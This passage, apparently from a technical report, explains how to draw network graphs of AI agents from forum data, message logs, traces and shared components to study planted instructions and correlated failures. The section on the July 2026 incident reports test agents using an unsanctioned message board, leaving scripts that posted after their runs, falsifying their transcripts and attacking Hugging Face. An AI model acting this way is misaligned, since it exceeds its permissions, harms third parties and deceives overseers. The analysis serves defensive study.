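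Leaving out the posts with unknown authors avoids exaggerating how concentrated upvotes are, but it also hides some very successful posts, whose upvotes were presumably real. Even if 16 different accounts wrote them, each would have averaged about 127,000 upvotes, while the median author had nine. A fuller treatment would report the results with the posts left out, with one author for all of them, and with 16 separate authors. The conclusion would hardly change here, because the Gini coefficient for upvotes was already 0.992 without these posts, on a scale where 0 means that every account has an equal share and 1 means that one account has everything.

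The consequences can be worse in a graph of comments. In Li's data, 174,282 comments had blank author fields, more than the four busiest accounts wrote combined. Li suggests automated commenting by the platform or an attempt to hide the source. If an analyst assigned all these comments to one node, that node would seem to have contact with a large part of the site. It would also create false paths. For example, if one unnamed author commented on a post by A, and B commented on a post by a different unnamed author, the graph would show a path from B to A that never existed.

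Firms can create the same problem with shared logins. If M and B both send mail as "assistant", the mail log lists one sender for two agents. The analyst can separate them only by matching the log with another record, such as one of when each agent was running.

### Who is left outside the graph

In *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* (1983), Laumann, Marsden and Prensky asked how researchers decide who belongs in a network. Researchers can include everyone who has a certain attribute (such as membership), has a certain relation to other members, or took part in a certain event. The distinction between realists and nominalists that Borgatti and Halgin use comes from the same work.

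The number of nodes on Moltbook depends heavily on which accounts are counted. More than 1.5 million agents had signed up by 2 February. Price and colleagues counted 15,083 accounts that posted or commented in the first twelve days, about 1% of that number. Their comment graph has 14,067 nodes because it leaves out about a thousand accounts that never commented on anyone else and had no recorded comments on their own posts. Their other main graph links accounts that posted in the same submolt. It has 10,191 nodes because it excludes accounts that only commented.

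Agents that only read Moltbook are missing from all these graphs. So are agents that only voted, because the site's interface shows vote counts but not who voted. Price and colleagues could also retrieve only direct comments on posts through the interface, so they missed accounts that only replied to comments. They acknowledge these gaps and describe their results as a picture of the visible, active core.

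Whether the gap matters depends on the harm. An agent that never posts doesn't influence Moltbook discussions, so a study of who sets the topics can safely ignore it, but the agent can still carry out a planted instruction. Similarly, if an analyst of the six-agent system counts only agents that send messages, B drops out, because it receives jobs from M and never replies. B makes the bookings, so the graph would omit the agent that can spend money.

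A boundary can also mix populations that behave differently. Ayan found that 109,959 of the 172,738 accounts that posted on Moltbook posted only token transactions. Posts across the whole site averaged 5.13 comments, but ordinary discussion posts averaged 11.54. An analyst who leaves out the token traffic will describe a more active site, even though the agents' behavior is the same.

A node also needs a boundary in time. Price and colleagues found that 59.2% of accounts had less than an hour between their first and last recorded actions. A graph of all twelve days treats these accounts like those that lasted the whole period, as if all of them could have passed something on at any time.

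### Identifiers for agents

Better identifiers would remove some of this guesswork. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system an identifier that the people and systems dealing with it could use to look up relevant information. An investigator could then tell three copies of R apart, but could trace them to an owner only if the information included one and somebody had checked it.

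Existing schemes mostly identify something larger than an instance. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, describes an agent with an "agent card", which can name the organisation that provides the agent. The card describes a service, which may run many instances. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each registered agent an entry that belongs to a blockchain address. This has the same weakness as Moltbook's handles, because one person can hold any number of addresses. The problem is easier inside a company, because the employer already knows who its staff are. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, gives agents their own entries in a company's directory and lets the company name a human sponsor for each.

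Registration also cannot prove who is acting at a given moment. If somebody posted with one of the leaked Moltbook keys, the record would still show the registered owner. A firm can log the instance, account, persistent agent, responsible owner and model version with every action, so that an analyst can later merge nodes in whatever way suits the harm being studied. If the log holds only an account name, the analyst cannot split that account into separate nodes.

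## Drawing edges from messages and replies

Once the nodes are fixed, an analyst can turn recorded events into edges. Every message has a sender and a receiver, but its record may name neither, in which case the analyst has to work them out from other information in the log.

### What a message record contains

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a client sends a request and a server responds. Google Cloud's reference for an A2A-style message lists fields for a message ID, a conversation ID, an optional task ID, a role, the content, and extra data. None of the standard fields identifies the sending or receiving agent.

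The role field comes closest, but it shows only which side of the exchange sent the message. In Docs.rs' *ra2a 0.10.0*, the documentation of a software library for the protocol, the role is "user" for the client and "agent" for the service that answers. In the six-agent system, O's message has the role "user" when O sends R a task, and so does M's when M passes a job to B, although O and M are both agents. An analyst who took "user" to mean a person would mistake both for humans.

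The analyst usually has to identify the client from the connection rather than the messages. The A2A project's 2025 specification treats agents as ordinary business applications and leaves authentication to established web security. The client's identity is therefore likely to be in a server's login records, which the analyst has to match with the messages.

Finding the event that led to a message can be just as hard. A2A messages have an attribute for the identifiers of related tasks, according to RubyDoc.info's *Class* page, so M's message to B could refer to the task that O gave M. If M leaves the attribute empty, the log holds two separate exchanges, and only their timing suggests that one led to the other.

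A message log also shows little of what happens inside an agent. A later version of the A2A specification states as a principle that agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. The log can show that R sent its findings to O, but checking whether O used them requires O's own records.

### What a trace adds

Traces fill part of this gap. A trace records what software did to handle one request, divided into timed steps called spans. Each span normally carries the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for traces, now has conventions for AI agents. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that tracing already had spans for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent. The new conventions add one, named "invoke_agent", and another for creating an agent.

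When O calls R, the trace gets an "invoke_agent" span, ideally with R's name on it. The analyst follows the parent identifiers up from that span, past any tool calls, to the first span that belongs to another agent. Here that agent is O, so the edge runs from O to R.

Small changes in the standard can remove edges from the graph. In an earlier version, copied by CNCFStack, an "invoke_agent" span should have the kind "client". According to Greptime, version 1.41 keeps "client" for calls to remote agents and uses "internal" for calls to agents in the same program. If O, R, W and C share one program, an analyst who counts only client spans, as the older version would suggest, now misses every task that O gives the other three.

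A firm's log may also mix records in old and new formats. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is still in "Development" status, and it advises tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier not to switch versions by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* asks tools to record a conversation identifier only when one is readily available, so a rule that groups events by conversation will miss those without one.

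TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the standard's fields for an agent's identifier, name and version show which software ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints. A trace might show that M's work led to B's booking without showing whether anyone had allowed B to spend the money.

### One log, two rules

In the first drawing of the six-agent system, each message is an edge from its sender to its receiver, and the graph has eight edges. Six of them form three mutual pairs, because O both sends messages to and receives messages from R, W and C.

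Now suppose every "invoke_agent" span is an edge from the caller to the agent it called. The graph has only five edges and no mutual pairs, because an answer comes back within the same span and adds no edge.

Reciprocity is the share of directed edges matched by an edge in the opposite direction. With *m* directed edges and *p* mutual pairs, it equals 2*p*/*m*. For the same agent behaviour, the message rule gives 6/8, or 75%, and the span rule gives 0/5, or 0%.

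### Five graphs of Moltbook comments

Even with a complete record of a forum, the receiver of a message can be open to interpretation. Suppose A writes a post, B comments on it, and C replies to B's comment. An analyst could draw an edge from C to B, whose comment C answered, or from C to A, whose post started the thread.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) draws the edge to B because it links each replier to the agent it replied to. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) uses essentially the same rule, as do Li and colleagues. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) instead links every commenter to the post's author. Price and colleagues do too, but they use only top-level comments, those made directly on a post, so C's reply would add nothing to their graph.

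| Study | Edge runs from the commenter to | Period in 2026 | Nodes | Directed edges | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | Post author, for top-level comments only | 28 January to 8 February | 14,067 | 109,032 | 1.0% |
| Holtz | Author of the post or comment replied to | 27 to 31 January | 5,981 | 70,145 | 19.7% |
| Hou and Ji | Parent commenter, or post author if there is none | Up to 2 February | 17,417 | 161,320 | No figure |
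| Li and colleagues | Parent commenter for replies, post author for other comments | Up to 4 February | 22,021 | 209,504 | 12.9% |
| Sodano and colleagues | Post author | Not stated | 39,924 | About 576,000 (estimate) | No figure |

Sodano and colleagues give no total for edges. The estimate comes from multiplying their 39,924 users by an average of 14.43 incoming edges each.

Hou and Ji define reciprocity with the usual formula and call it "suppressed", but don't publish a value. As evidence, they counted the patterns that edges form among groups of three agents, in a random sample of 5,000. They then compared the counts with those from graphs in which they had shuffled the edges but kept each agent's number of incoming and outgoing edges. Patterns with mutual ties were rarer in the real graph than in the shuffled ones. This check is useful because it accounts for some agents commenting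 far more than others. But nearly every other connected pattern was rarer too, so the result doesn't show that mutual ties were unusually scarce compared with one-way ties.

### Why reciprocity ranges from 1.0% to 19.7%

Holtz reports 70,145 directed edges and 63,246 undirected edges. Ignoring direction merges two opposite edges into one, so the difference of 6,899 is the number of mutual pairs. Each pair contains two directed edges, so 13,798 of the 70,145 directed edges are reciprocated, which matches the published 19.7%. The same subtraction for Price and colleagues, 109,032 minus 108,512, gives only 520 mutual pairs, although their graph has more than twice as many agents.

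The edge rule probably explains much of the gap. Suppose A writes a post, B comments and A answers B. Under Holtz's rule, the comment creates an edge from B to A and the answer creates one from A to B, so the pair is mutual. Under the top-level rule, A's answer doesn't count, so the pair becomes mutual only if A also comments on a post by B. The rule therefore leaves out the most obvious way for an author to return a tie. Price and colleagues had little choice, since they could download only direct comments. They describe their graph as a record of attention to posts and warn that it doesn't capture whole conversations.

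This explanation is an inference, since none of the five studies reports reciprocity under both rules for the same data. It also probably doesn't explain all of Holtz's 6,899 mutual pairs. Some likely came from agents commenting on each other's posts, which the top-level rule would also count. His 13,875 posts averaged 7.70 direct comments each, or about 106,800 in total, which leaves about 8,200 of the 115,031 comments as replies to other comments. More than four in five of those replies would have had to complete a new mutual pair to produce all 6,899 pairs. That seems too high, since some were surely second answers to the same agent or remarks between two commenters.

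Missing posts are another likely cause. Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts up to 8 February, while Li and colleagues had 122,438 from the period up to 4 February. For 30 January alone, Price and colleagues have 3,040 comments and Holtz has about 57,600, though part of that gap comes from their different limits on comments per post.

Missing posts reduce measured reciprocity because, under the top-level rule, a mutual pair needs a post by each agent. A dataset with one in six posts retains about one in six edges but only about one in 36 mutual pairs, so reciprocity falls to about a sixth of its true value. On this rough calculation, the 1.0% that Price and colleagues found could correspond to about 6% in complete data. The calculation assumes that posts went missing at random and that each edge depends on a single post, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true.

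The dates seem to matter less. Price and colleagues also drew a graph of the period before 4 February, and its reciprocity was 0.8%, close to the figure for all twelve days. Li and colleagues covered almost the same period with a rule that includes replies, and found 12.9%. Still, Li and colleagues got a different result from Holtz with nearly the same rule. The site had grown a great deal between the two collections, and they counted only English-language posts. Either could have lowered their figure.

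Running both rules on one dataset would settle the question. Somebody could delete the 8,200 or so replies to comments from Holtz's data and recalculate reciprocity. A result near 1% would mean that the edge rule explains most of the gap. If reciprocity stayed above 10%, the missing posts would be a better explanation.

*MoltGraph* (2026) uses a similar design for other measures, drawing three graphs from one 30-day Moltbook dataset with 11,874 agents. One graph links agents to each other, and another links agents to posts. Average clustering, which measures how often a node's neighbours are also connected to each other, ranged from 0.61 to 0.75 across the three graphs. Because the data are the same, the spread comes from how the graphs were drawn.

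### Comparing agents with people

Holtz calls 19.7% low because researchers have found 30% to 70% in some human social networks. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 30% to 60% for Reddit, but also 22% for followers on Twitter, which is close to Holtz's figure. These percentages also depend on how edges are defined. A follow lasts until the user ends it, whereas a comment is a single event. Comparing follower ties on one site with comments on another therefore mixes a difference in behaviour with a difference in what an edge means.

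*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) avoids this problem by drawing comment networks for both Moltbook and Reddit. It compares how often each pattern of edges among three users occurs in the two networks. One user commenting on two others, with no other contact among the three, was much more common on Moltbook. Reddit had more chains of comments and more mutual exchange. This comparison is better evidence that Moltbook was less reciprocal than Reddit, but it doesn't measure the difference as a percentage of edges.

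A mutual pair is also weak evidence of a conversation. If B comments on A's post on Monday and A comments on an unrelated post by B on Friday, the graph for the week shows a mutual tie. To measure conversation, an analyst can instead calculate the share of comments that receive a reply. In Holtz's data, only 6.5% did, and no thread went more than five levels deep.

### Which way the edge points

In all five graphs, edges point from the commenter to the agent that received the comment. This suits studies of attention, because an agent with many incoming edges has drawn comments from many others. But the edges point the wrong way for tracing a planted instruction. If B reads an instruction in A's post and then comments, the edge runs from B to A even though the instruction travelled from A to B.

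A model of how instructions spread through posts must therefore reverse the edges, or the simulated instruction would move from readers to authors. In Price and colleagues' graph, one agent commented on posts by 3,473 others. With the original edges, it looks able to pass an instruction to all of them. Reversing the edges shows that it was exposed to posts from 3,473 authors, which makes it one of the agents most likely to pick up an instruction.

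When one of a firm's agents sends another a message, the edge usually points from sender to recipient. If O sends R a task, for example, the edge runs from O to R. A forum comment's edge points toward the commenter instead, because the analyst uses the comment as evidence that the commenter read something earlier.

B's comment may also contain its own instruction. If A reads the comment, that instruction travels from B to A, along the original edge. A reply from A is good evidence that A read the comment, but without a reply the analyst usually can't tell. A graph of possible spread on a forum therefore needs a reversed edge for each comment, plus an edge in the original direction where there is evidence that the recipient read the comment.

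Even a commenter may not have read the post. Holtz found that 34.1% of Moltbook messages were exact duplicates, and one text appeared 2,623 times. Among posts that received a comment, the median wait for the first was 24 seconds. A fast agent could read a post in that time, but a script could also paste the same text under every new post without reading any. After reversal, such a script would have incoming edges from many authors, even though none of their posts could have influenced it.

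Silent readers cause the opposite error because they leave no edges. If 500 agents read a post with a planted instruction and three of them comment, the graph has only three edges. An analyst could guess the number of silent readers per comment, but would still not know where to draw their edges.

### Weights and cut-offs

The weight of an edge in these graphs is usually the number of comments from one agent to another. Sodano and colleagues report that in-degree, the number of different agents that commented on an agent's posts, had a mean of 14.43 and a median of 6. In-strength, the total number of comments those posts received, had a mean of 37.40 and a median of 8.

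Dividing the two means gives about 2.6 comments per edge. The medians are much closer together than the means, so the typical agent probably received little more than one comment from each commenter, while a minority of agents received many comments from the same commenters.

In-strength and in-degree can rank agents differently. Suppose one author receives one comment from each of 30 agents and another receives 30 comments from a single agent. Both have an in-strength of 30, but their in-degrees are 30 and 1. If the analyst then drops every edge with fewer than five comments, the author with the larger audience loses all 30 edges and disappears from the graph, while the other keeps its only edge.

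Sodano and colleagues drew the network using only edges with at least five comments, though they report in-degree for the whole graph. This cut-off removes at least 60% of the edges, or roughly 347,000, because the average edge has only 2.59 comments. Let *f* be the share of edges with at least five comments. Every other edge has at least one, so the average must be at least 5*f* + (1 − *f*), which means *f* can't exceed 1.59/4, or about 40%. The true loss is probably larger, because a few pairs with dozens of comments would raise the average considerably.

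The remaining edges show repeated contact, which is useful for studying lasting attention or possible collusion, but they also tend to overrepresent automated commenters. One account in Sodano and colleagues' data wrote 120,969 comments, about 8% of the total, while the median account wrote one. The busiest account had fewer than 40,000 other users to comment on, so it must have averaged at least three comments per user it reached.

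A cut-off of five interactions removes all one-off contacts, so it is a poor choice for studying planted instructions, where one reading may be enough to affect an agent. It can also turn a mutual tie into a one-way tie. If B comments on A's posts six times and A answers twice, only the edge from B to A remains. Two studies with the same edge rule could therefore report different reciprocity if only one removed weak edges first.

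The same cut-off is also stricter for data collected over a short period than over a long one. Price and colleagues' data averages at most 1.8 comments per edge, so a cut-off of five would keep no more than about 19% of their edges. To compare graphs from periods of different lengths, an analyst could set the cut-off as a rate, such as five comments a week. It is safer to store every edge with its full count and apply the cut-off afterwards, so that others can check whether the main result holds at a cut-off of one or two comments.

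The number of events isn't always the best weight. Five copies of a comment in one thread and five comments on five different days both give a weight of five, although the second is better evidence of a lasting tie. Counting separate days or posts would distinguish them. Retries cause a similar problem in traces. If O's call to R fails three times before it works, the trace may hold four "invoke_agent" spans for one task. Counting tasks is better for measuring how much work O gives R, but measuring how often R fails requires all four spans.

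## Drawing edges through shared spaces and shared components

Even a complete log of messages would leave out M's notes in the shared store and the models that the six agents run on. An analyst worried about a false note or a faulty model needs edges that don't depend on messages.

### Two ways to draw a shared store

The second drawing of the six agents used read-after-write edges, which ran from M to the four agents that read its notes. To draw them, the analyst needs a record of both the writes and the reads.

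A co-participation edge joins two agents because both were active in the same group or place. It has no direction and can be drawn without a record of who read what. M, R, W, C and B all use the store, so each of the 10 pairs among them gets an edge. Only four of those pairs also have a read-after-write edge. The other six are pairs of readers, such as R and B, who passed nothing to each other through the store.

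Read-after-write edges are more precise, but they need logs that record which version each agent read. Suppose M writes a note at 9:00 and R reads it at 9:05. M adds a false figure at 9:10, and W reads the note at 9:15. Without version numbers, R and W have identical edges from M, although only W saw the false figure. An agent that opens a folder with notes by 50 writers may also get 50 incoming edges even if it uses only one note, so an edge is evidence of exposure, not influence.

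Public platforms rarely publish who read what. Researchers who want to study a shared space from outside therefore tend to fall back on co-participation.

### How 12,039 links became 32 million edges

Price and colleagues drew a co-participation graph of Moltbook in addition to their graph of comments. They started with a list that links each agent to every submolt where it posted at least once. Further posts in the same submolt don't strengthen the link. The list has 10,191 agents, 759 submolts and 12,039 links, or an average of 1.18 submolts per agent.

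They then joined every two agents that had posted in the same submolt. The result has 31,995,740 edges, about 62% of all possible pairs.

A single large group can produce nearly all of these edges, which Price and colleagues call the "town-square" effect. A group of *k* posters contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so 8,000 posters would form 31,996,000 pairs, 260 more than the whole graph has. No submolt can therefore have had 8,000 posters, but the main one, m/general, probably had nearly that many.

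The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the group, so the co-participation graph also gains edges faster than the platform gains agents. The graph for the period before 4 February has 5,472 agents. The graph for all twelve days has 86% more agents and 266% more edges. Over the same periods, the number of agents in the comment graph rose by 88%, but its edges rose by only 133%. The number of co-participation edges per agent doubled because m/general became more crowded, but an analyst might think that agents were interacting more with each other.

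Other statistics for the co-participation graph are just as misleading. Two neighbours of the same agent are joined to each other 99.1% of the time, compared with 2.6% in the comment graph. This follows from a rule that joins everyone in a submolt to everyone else, though in a human network it would suggest an extraordinarily close community. Nor does an edge necessarily mean contact, since an agent that posted once in m/general in January and never returned still has an edge to an agent that first posted there on 8 February. An analyst who took edges for contact would conclude from the average path length of 1.36 steps that a planted instruction could reach almost any agent in a step or two.

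### How much should a large group count?

One remedy is to give less weight to edges that come from large groups. Price and colleagues compare three formulas. In each, the weight of an edge between two agents is the sum of the contributions from the submolts they share, and *k* is the number of agents that posted in a submolt.

| Weighting | Added to each pair in the submolt | Total weight from the submolt | Total if *k* = 8,000 | Total if *k* = 5 |
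|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap count | 1 | *k*(*k* − 1)/2 | 31,996,000 | 10 |
| Degree-normalised | 1/(*k* − 1) | *k*/2 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Pair-normalised | 2/(*k*(*k* − 1)) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the overlap count, the large group has about 3.2 million times the weight of the small one. The degree-normalised formula reduces this ratio to 1,600, and the pair-normalised formula gives the two groups equal weight.

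Price and colleagues use the degree-normalised version by default. It gives more weight to sharing a small group, since two agents that both post in a group of five probably have more to do with each other than two that both post in a group of thousands. They reject pair-normalisation because it shrinks the weights so much that sharing several submolts makes little difference.

Under their weighting, a submolt with *k* posters gives each poster *k* − 1 edges of weight 1/(*k* − 1). These add up to 1, so an agent's total edge weight equals the number of submolts it shares with at least one other poster. The analyst could have read that number off the original list without drawing any agent-to-agent edges.

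Whether a large group should get less weight depends on the harm. The discount makes sense for collusion, since agents that keep turning up in the same small groups are worth a closer look. It is a poor guide for planted instructions because it ignores how many agents might read a post. A post can reach up to 7,999 other posters in a group of 8,000 and up to four in a group of five, yet the weights of the poster's edges add up to 1 in either group.

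None of the formulas removes an edge. Any statistic that ignores weights, such as path length, comes out the same under all three.

### Communities in the two graphs

Price and colleagues also divided both graphs into communities, meaning sets of agents with more edges among themselves than to the rest. They judged the divisions by modularity. For each community, let *w* be the weight of the edges inside it, *s* the sum of its members' total edge weights, and *W* the weight of the whole graph. Modularity is the sum over all communities of

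*w*/*W* − γ(*s*/2*W*)²

The first term is the share of weight that lies inside the community, and the second is the share expected there by chance, multiplied by γ. γ is called the resolution, and a larger value tends to produce smaller communities. Price and colleagues set it to 2 for both graphs because the usual value of 1 gave a few enormous communities.

| | Co-participation graph | Comment graph |
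|---|---|---|
| Edges used | Top 10% by weight, about 3.2 million | All 108,512, ignoring direction |
| Communities | 79 | 56 |
| Largest community | 7,291 agents | 1,791 agents |
| Median community | 4 agents | 128 agents |
| Modularity | 0.653 | 0.299 |
| Edges between communities | 35.2% | 69.6% |

Price and colleagues conclude that commenting crosses community boundaries much more readily than posting does. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven because they reduced only the co-participation graph to its heaviest edges, which tends to make communities look more separate. The rule for drawing edges has a similar effect, since 88.3% of posting agents used only one submolt and so cannot have co-participation edges outside it.

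The cut also looks doubtful. Price and colleagues meant it to remove the background of weak ties from m/general. Pairs that share only m/general all have the same weight, the lowest in the graph. Only 1,191 agents posted in more than one submolt, so if m/general had nearly 8,000 posters, about 6,800 of them posted nowhere else and all their edges have that lowest weight. A cut by weight should have removed those edges together and left thousands of agents with none, yet 9,999 agents still have edges afterwards. The cut therefore seems to have kept some of these equal edges and dropped others for a reason unrelated to weight, such as their order in a file. If so, the 0.653 and the 35.2% partly depend on which of the equal edges happened to be kept.

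A fairer test would shuffle the original list, keeping each agent's number of submolts and each submolt's number of posters, and redraw the co-participation graph. If the new graph's modularity were also near 0.65, that figure would be little evidence of how agents chose whom to post alongside.

Removing the submolts with more than 100 members shrinks the graph to 804 agents and 3,368 edges, in 99 communities with a modularity of 0.90. Price and colleagues take this as evidence of many small, tightly knit groups that the full graph hides. These communities are a useful list of places to look, although they cover only 8% of posting agents. The 0.90 can't be compared with the 0.653, because Price and colleagues calculated the 0.90 at a resolution of 1 rather than 2, and a resolution of 2 always gives a lower score for the same division.

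A dense group is also weaker evidence of coordination than it looks. Among the 100 agents with the highest total edge weight, Price and colleagues found 14 accounts with similar names, all promoting the cryptocurrency Nano, that were nearly all joined to one another. One shared submolt would be enough to join all 14, so their names and single topic are better reasons to suspect that somebody was coordinating them.

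The analyst can usually avoid these problems by keeping the submolts as nodes. The original list of 12,039 links is about 2,700 times smaller than the graph drawn from it, and the analyst can still use it to draw that graph later with any of the three weightings.

### Twelve hundred agents that should have had no edges

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and intended each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack.

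A graph of OpenAI's intended design would accurately show these agents as 1,200 nodes with no edges, but it would be useless for estimating what one agent could pass to another.

The board was inside an internal package repository, from which the agents installed software. A graph with shared components as nodes would have linked all 1,200 supposedly separate agents to that repository from the start, though it couldn't have shown that they would use it to communicate.

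Even when the board is known, the graph depends on the rule for drawing edges. Joining every two agents that used the board gives 719,400 co-participation edges. That is every possible pair, so the graph doesn't show who affected whom. Drawing edges only to named recipients leaves out too many connections. METR counted 63,363 messages that were not files and 24,778 messages aimed at particular agents. On those figures, about 61% of the non-file messages would add no edge, although any agent on the board could read them.

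Read-after-write edges avoid both faults, but they require a record of who read each message. METR's investigators had much of that record. They had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and they traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

One small episode shows what such tracing can add. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody ever used. About five hours later, a second agent set up its own, and METR believes it had the idea independently. Later, a different agent looked inside someone else's mailbox and copied the arrangement. A graph of named recipients would miss that last agent because nobody had addressed anything to it. A co-participation graph would join all these agents without distinguishing the copy from the independent invention.

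An agent can add edges after its run ends. Some agents left scripts that posted to the board after their runs were over, and METR counted 351 messages connected with this practice. An analyst who deletes all edges dated after an agent's last action would lose whatever those messages passed on.

METR's records are also incomplete. METR estimates that they include slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and it found signs that the agents also communicated in places the records don't cover. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts. Any graph built from these data would therefore miss some edges, though probably not many.

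About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same research model, and all had tasks from the same benchmark. Agents that share a model and face the same overcrowded board may well think of the same solution without any contact. An analyst who found only the two independent mailboxes might draw an edge between their owners, although the shared model is the more likely link.

### Components as nodes

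An analyst can record a shared model by drawing a common-component edge between every two agents that run on it, or by giving the model its own node and linking each agent to it. In the six-agent system, the first method gives six edges among O, R, W and C for model X, and one between M and B for model Y. The second takes six links in all, one for each agent.

With six agents, it hardly matters whether the graph links every pair that shares a model or links each agent to a separate node for that model. With 1,000 agents on one model, the first method needs 499,500 edges and the second needs 1,000, much as with m/general. Separate nodes also keep details that pairwise edges lose. The link from an agent to its model can include the version and whether the agent has a fallback. Links between components can show when two different tools depend on the same software library or supplier. To see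 which agents would be affected if model X failed, the analyst removes the model's node and looks for the agents that were linked to it.

The shared store belongs in this graph too. M, R, W, C and B all depend on it, so an outage would affect all five agents, while a false note from M would reach only the other four. The analyst needs one layer that treats the store as a component, to cover outages, and another that treats it as a channel, to cover false notes.

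*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a large graph of this kind. It covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server. Tounoussi and colleagues collected 78,302 candidate server projects, then searched public code repositories for configuration files that name servers. They matched 5,975 of the 9,200 entries they found to a server, which gave 5,138 distinct repository-server pairs. The data also list 662,693 software dependencies of the server projects, so an analyst can trace a repository to its server and then to the libraries that server depends on.

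About 35% of the entries match no known server, so the graph may not link two repositories that both use one of those servers. A wrong match creates a false link, and Tounoussi and colleagues have not yet measured how often that happens. Even a correct match shows only that somebody configured the server, and its failure would not affect a project that never calls it.

### How many agents depend on the same thing?

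*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agent products, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. If each product used only one of these three families, even an equal split would give 135 common-component edges among the 435 possible pairs.

A model family, however, includes many models and versions, and a fault in one version need not affect the next. Linking agents that use the same family is reasonable for studying an outage at the supplier or a sudden change in its terms, but an analyst worried about a particular mistake should record the exact version.

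Tools raise the same question of how broad a component should be. The broadest option is to treat the whole Model Context Protocol (MCP) as one node. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) identified 33,319 active GitHub repositories connected with MCP by June 2026, and estimated that 93.7% use it to build something else rather than study or extend it. A single MCP node would connect nearly all of these projects, which would be useful for almost nothing except analyzing a flaw in the protocol itself.

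There is less evidence on concentration among individual servers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) matched 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download figures and found that tools for IT work made up 90% of downloads. On Smithery, a platform that counts uses, the share was 80%. Both figures show that agents mostly use MCP for IT work, but not whether they depend on a few servers, since hundreds could share that 90%. Downloads also count installations rather than uses, and leave out servers that run remotely.

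Concentration may be greater among the libraries that servers use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 8,060 working servers and reports "supply-chain monocultures", in which many servers depend on the same software. Python servers tend to check their inputs with the pydantic library, and TypeScript servers with zod. A flaw in either could affect servers that appear unrelated in a directory. But the study also found that Go and Rust servers have no equivalent library and rely on handwritten checks, which it considers less safe. Replacing a shared library with many separate ones could therefore reduce joint failures but increase failures overall.

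Server registries could also be shared components, because a malicious entry in a popular one might reach many users. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from several registries in mid-2025, and the largest registry held more than 20,000, or roughly 30%. The registries only partly overlap. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared three and found 862 servers in all three and 3,494 only in MCP.so. Many of the entries in these counts may be unused. *A Measurement Study* found that more than half the ecosystem it examined consisted of placeholders, copies or abandoned projects.

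There seem to be no comparable figures for skill registries, which distribute packaged instructions and scripts for agents. For servers, counting how many repositories in MCP-Eco name each one could give a first estimate of dependence. If the ten most common servers accounted for half of the 5,138 pairs, that would be much better evidence than the size of a directory.

A heavily used tool is also less dangerous if agents can switch to another. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, partly to find tools that do similar jobs. A similar tool helps in an outage if somebody has already set it up. It protects less against a bug if it is a copy of the original, because it probably has the same bug.

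### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If W writes a report and C checks it, and both agents run on model X, C may overlook an error for the same reason that W made it. How much it helps to move C to a different model depends on whether different models fail on different things.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

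After the comparison allowed for the models' accuracy, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. A graph that joins models by company would therefore miss most of the overlap. More accurate models also had more errors in common. In one case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

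In a simulation from the same research, 20 firms each chose a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible method would reject, and some firms chose the same model by chance, so shared mistakes explain only part of the difference.

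More recent tests also suggest that different models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote is weaker evidence of shared errors, because many poor models can outvote a few good ones even when their errors are unrelated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models consistently gave some of the same wrong answers, but the comparison covered only 46 questions. It also mentions a less worrying explanation, that some questions may be flawed. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will count as making the same error.

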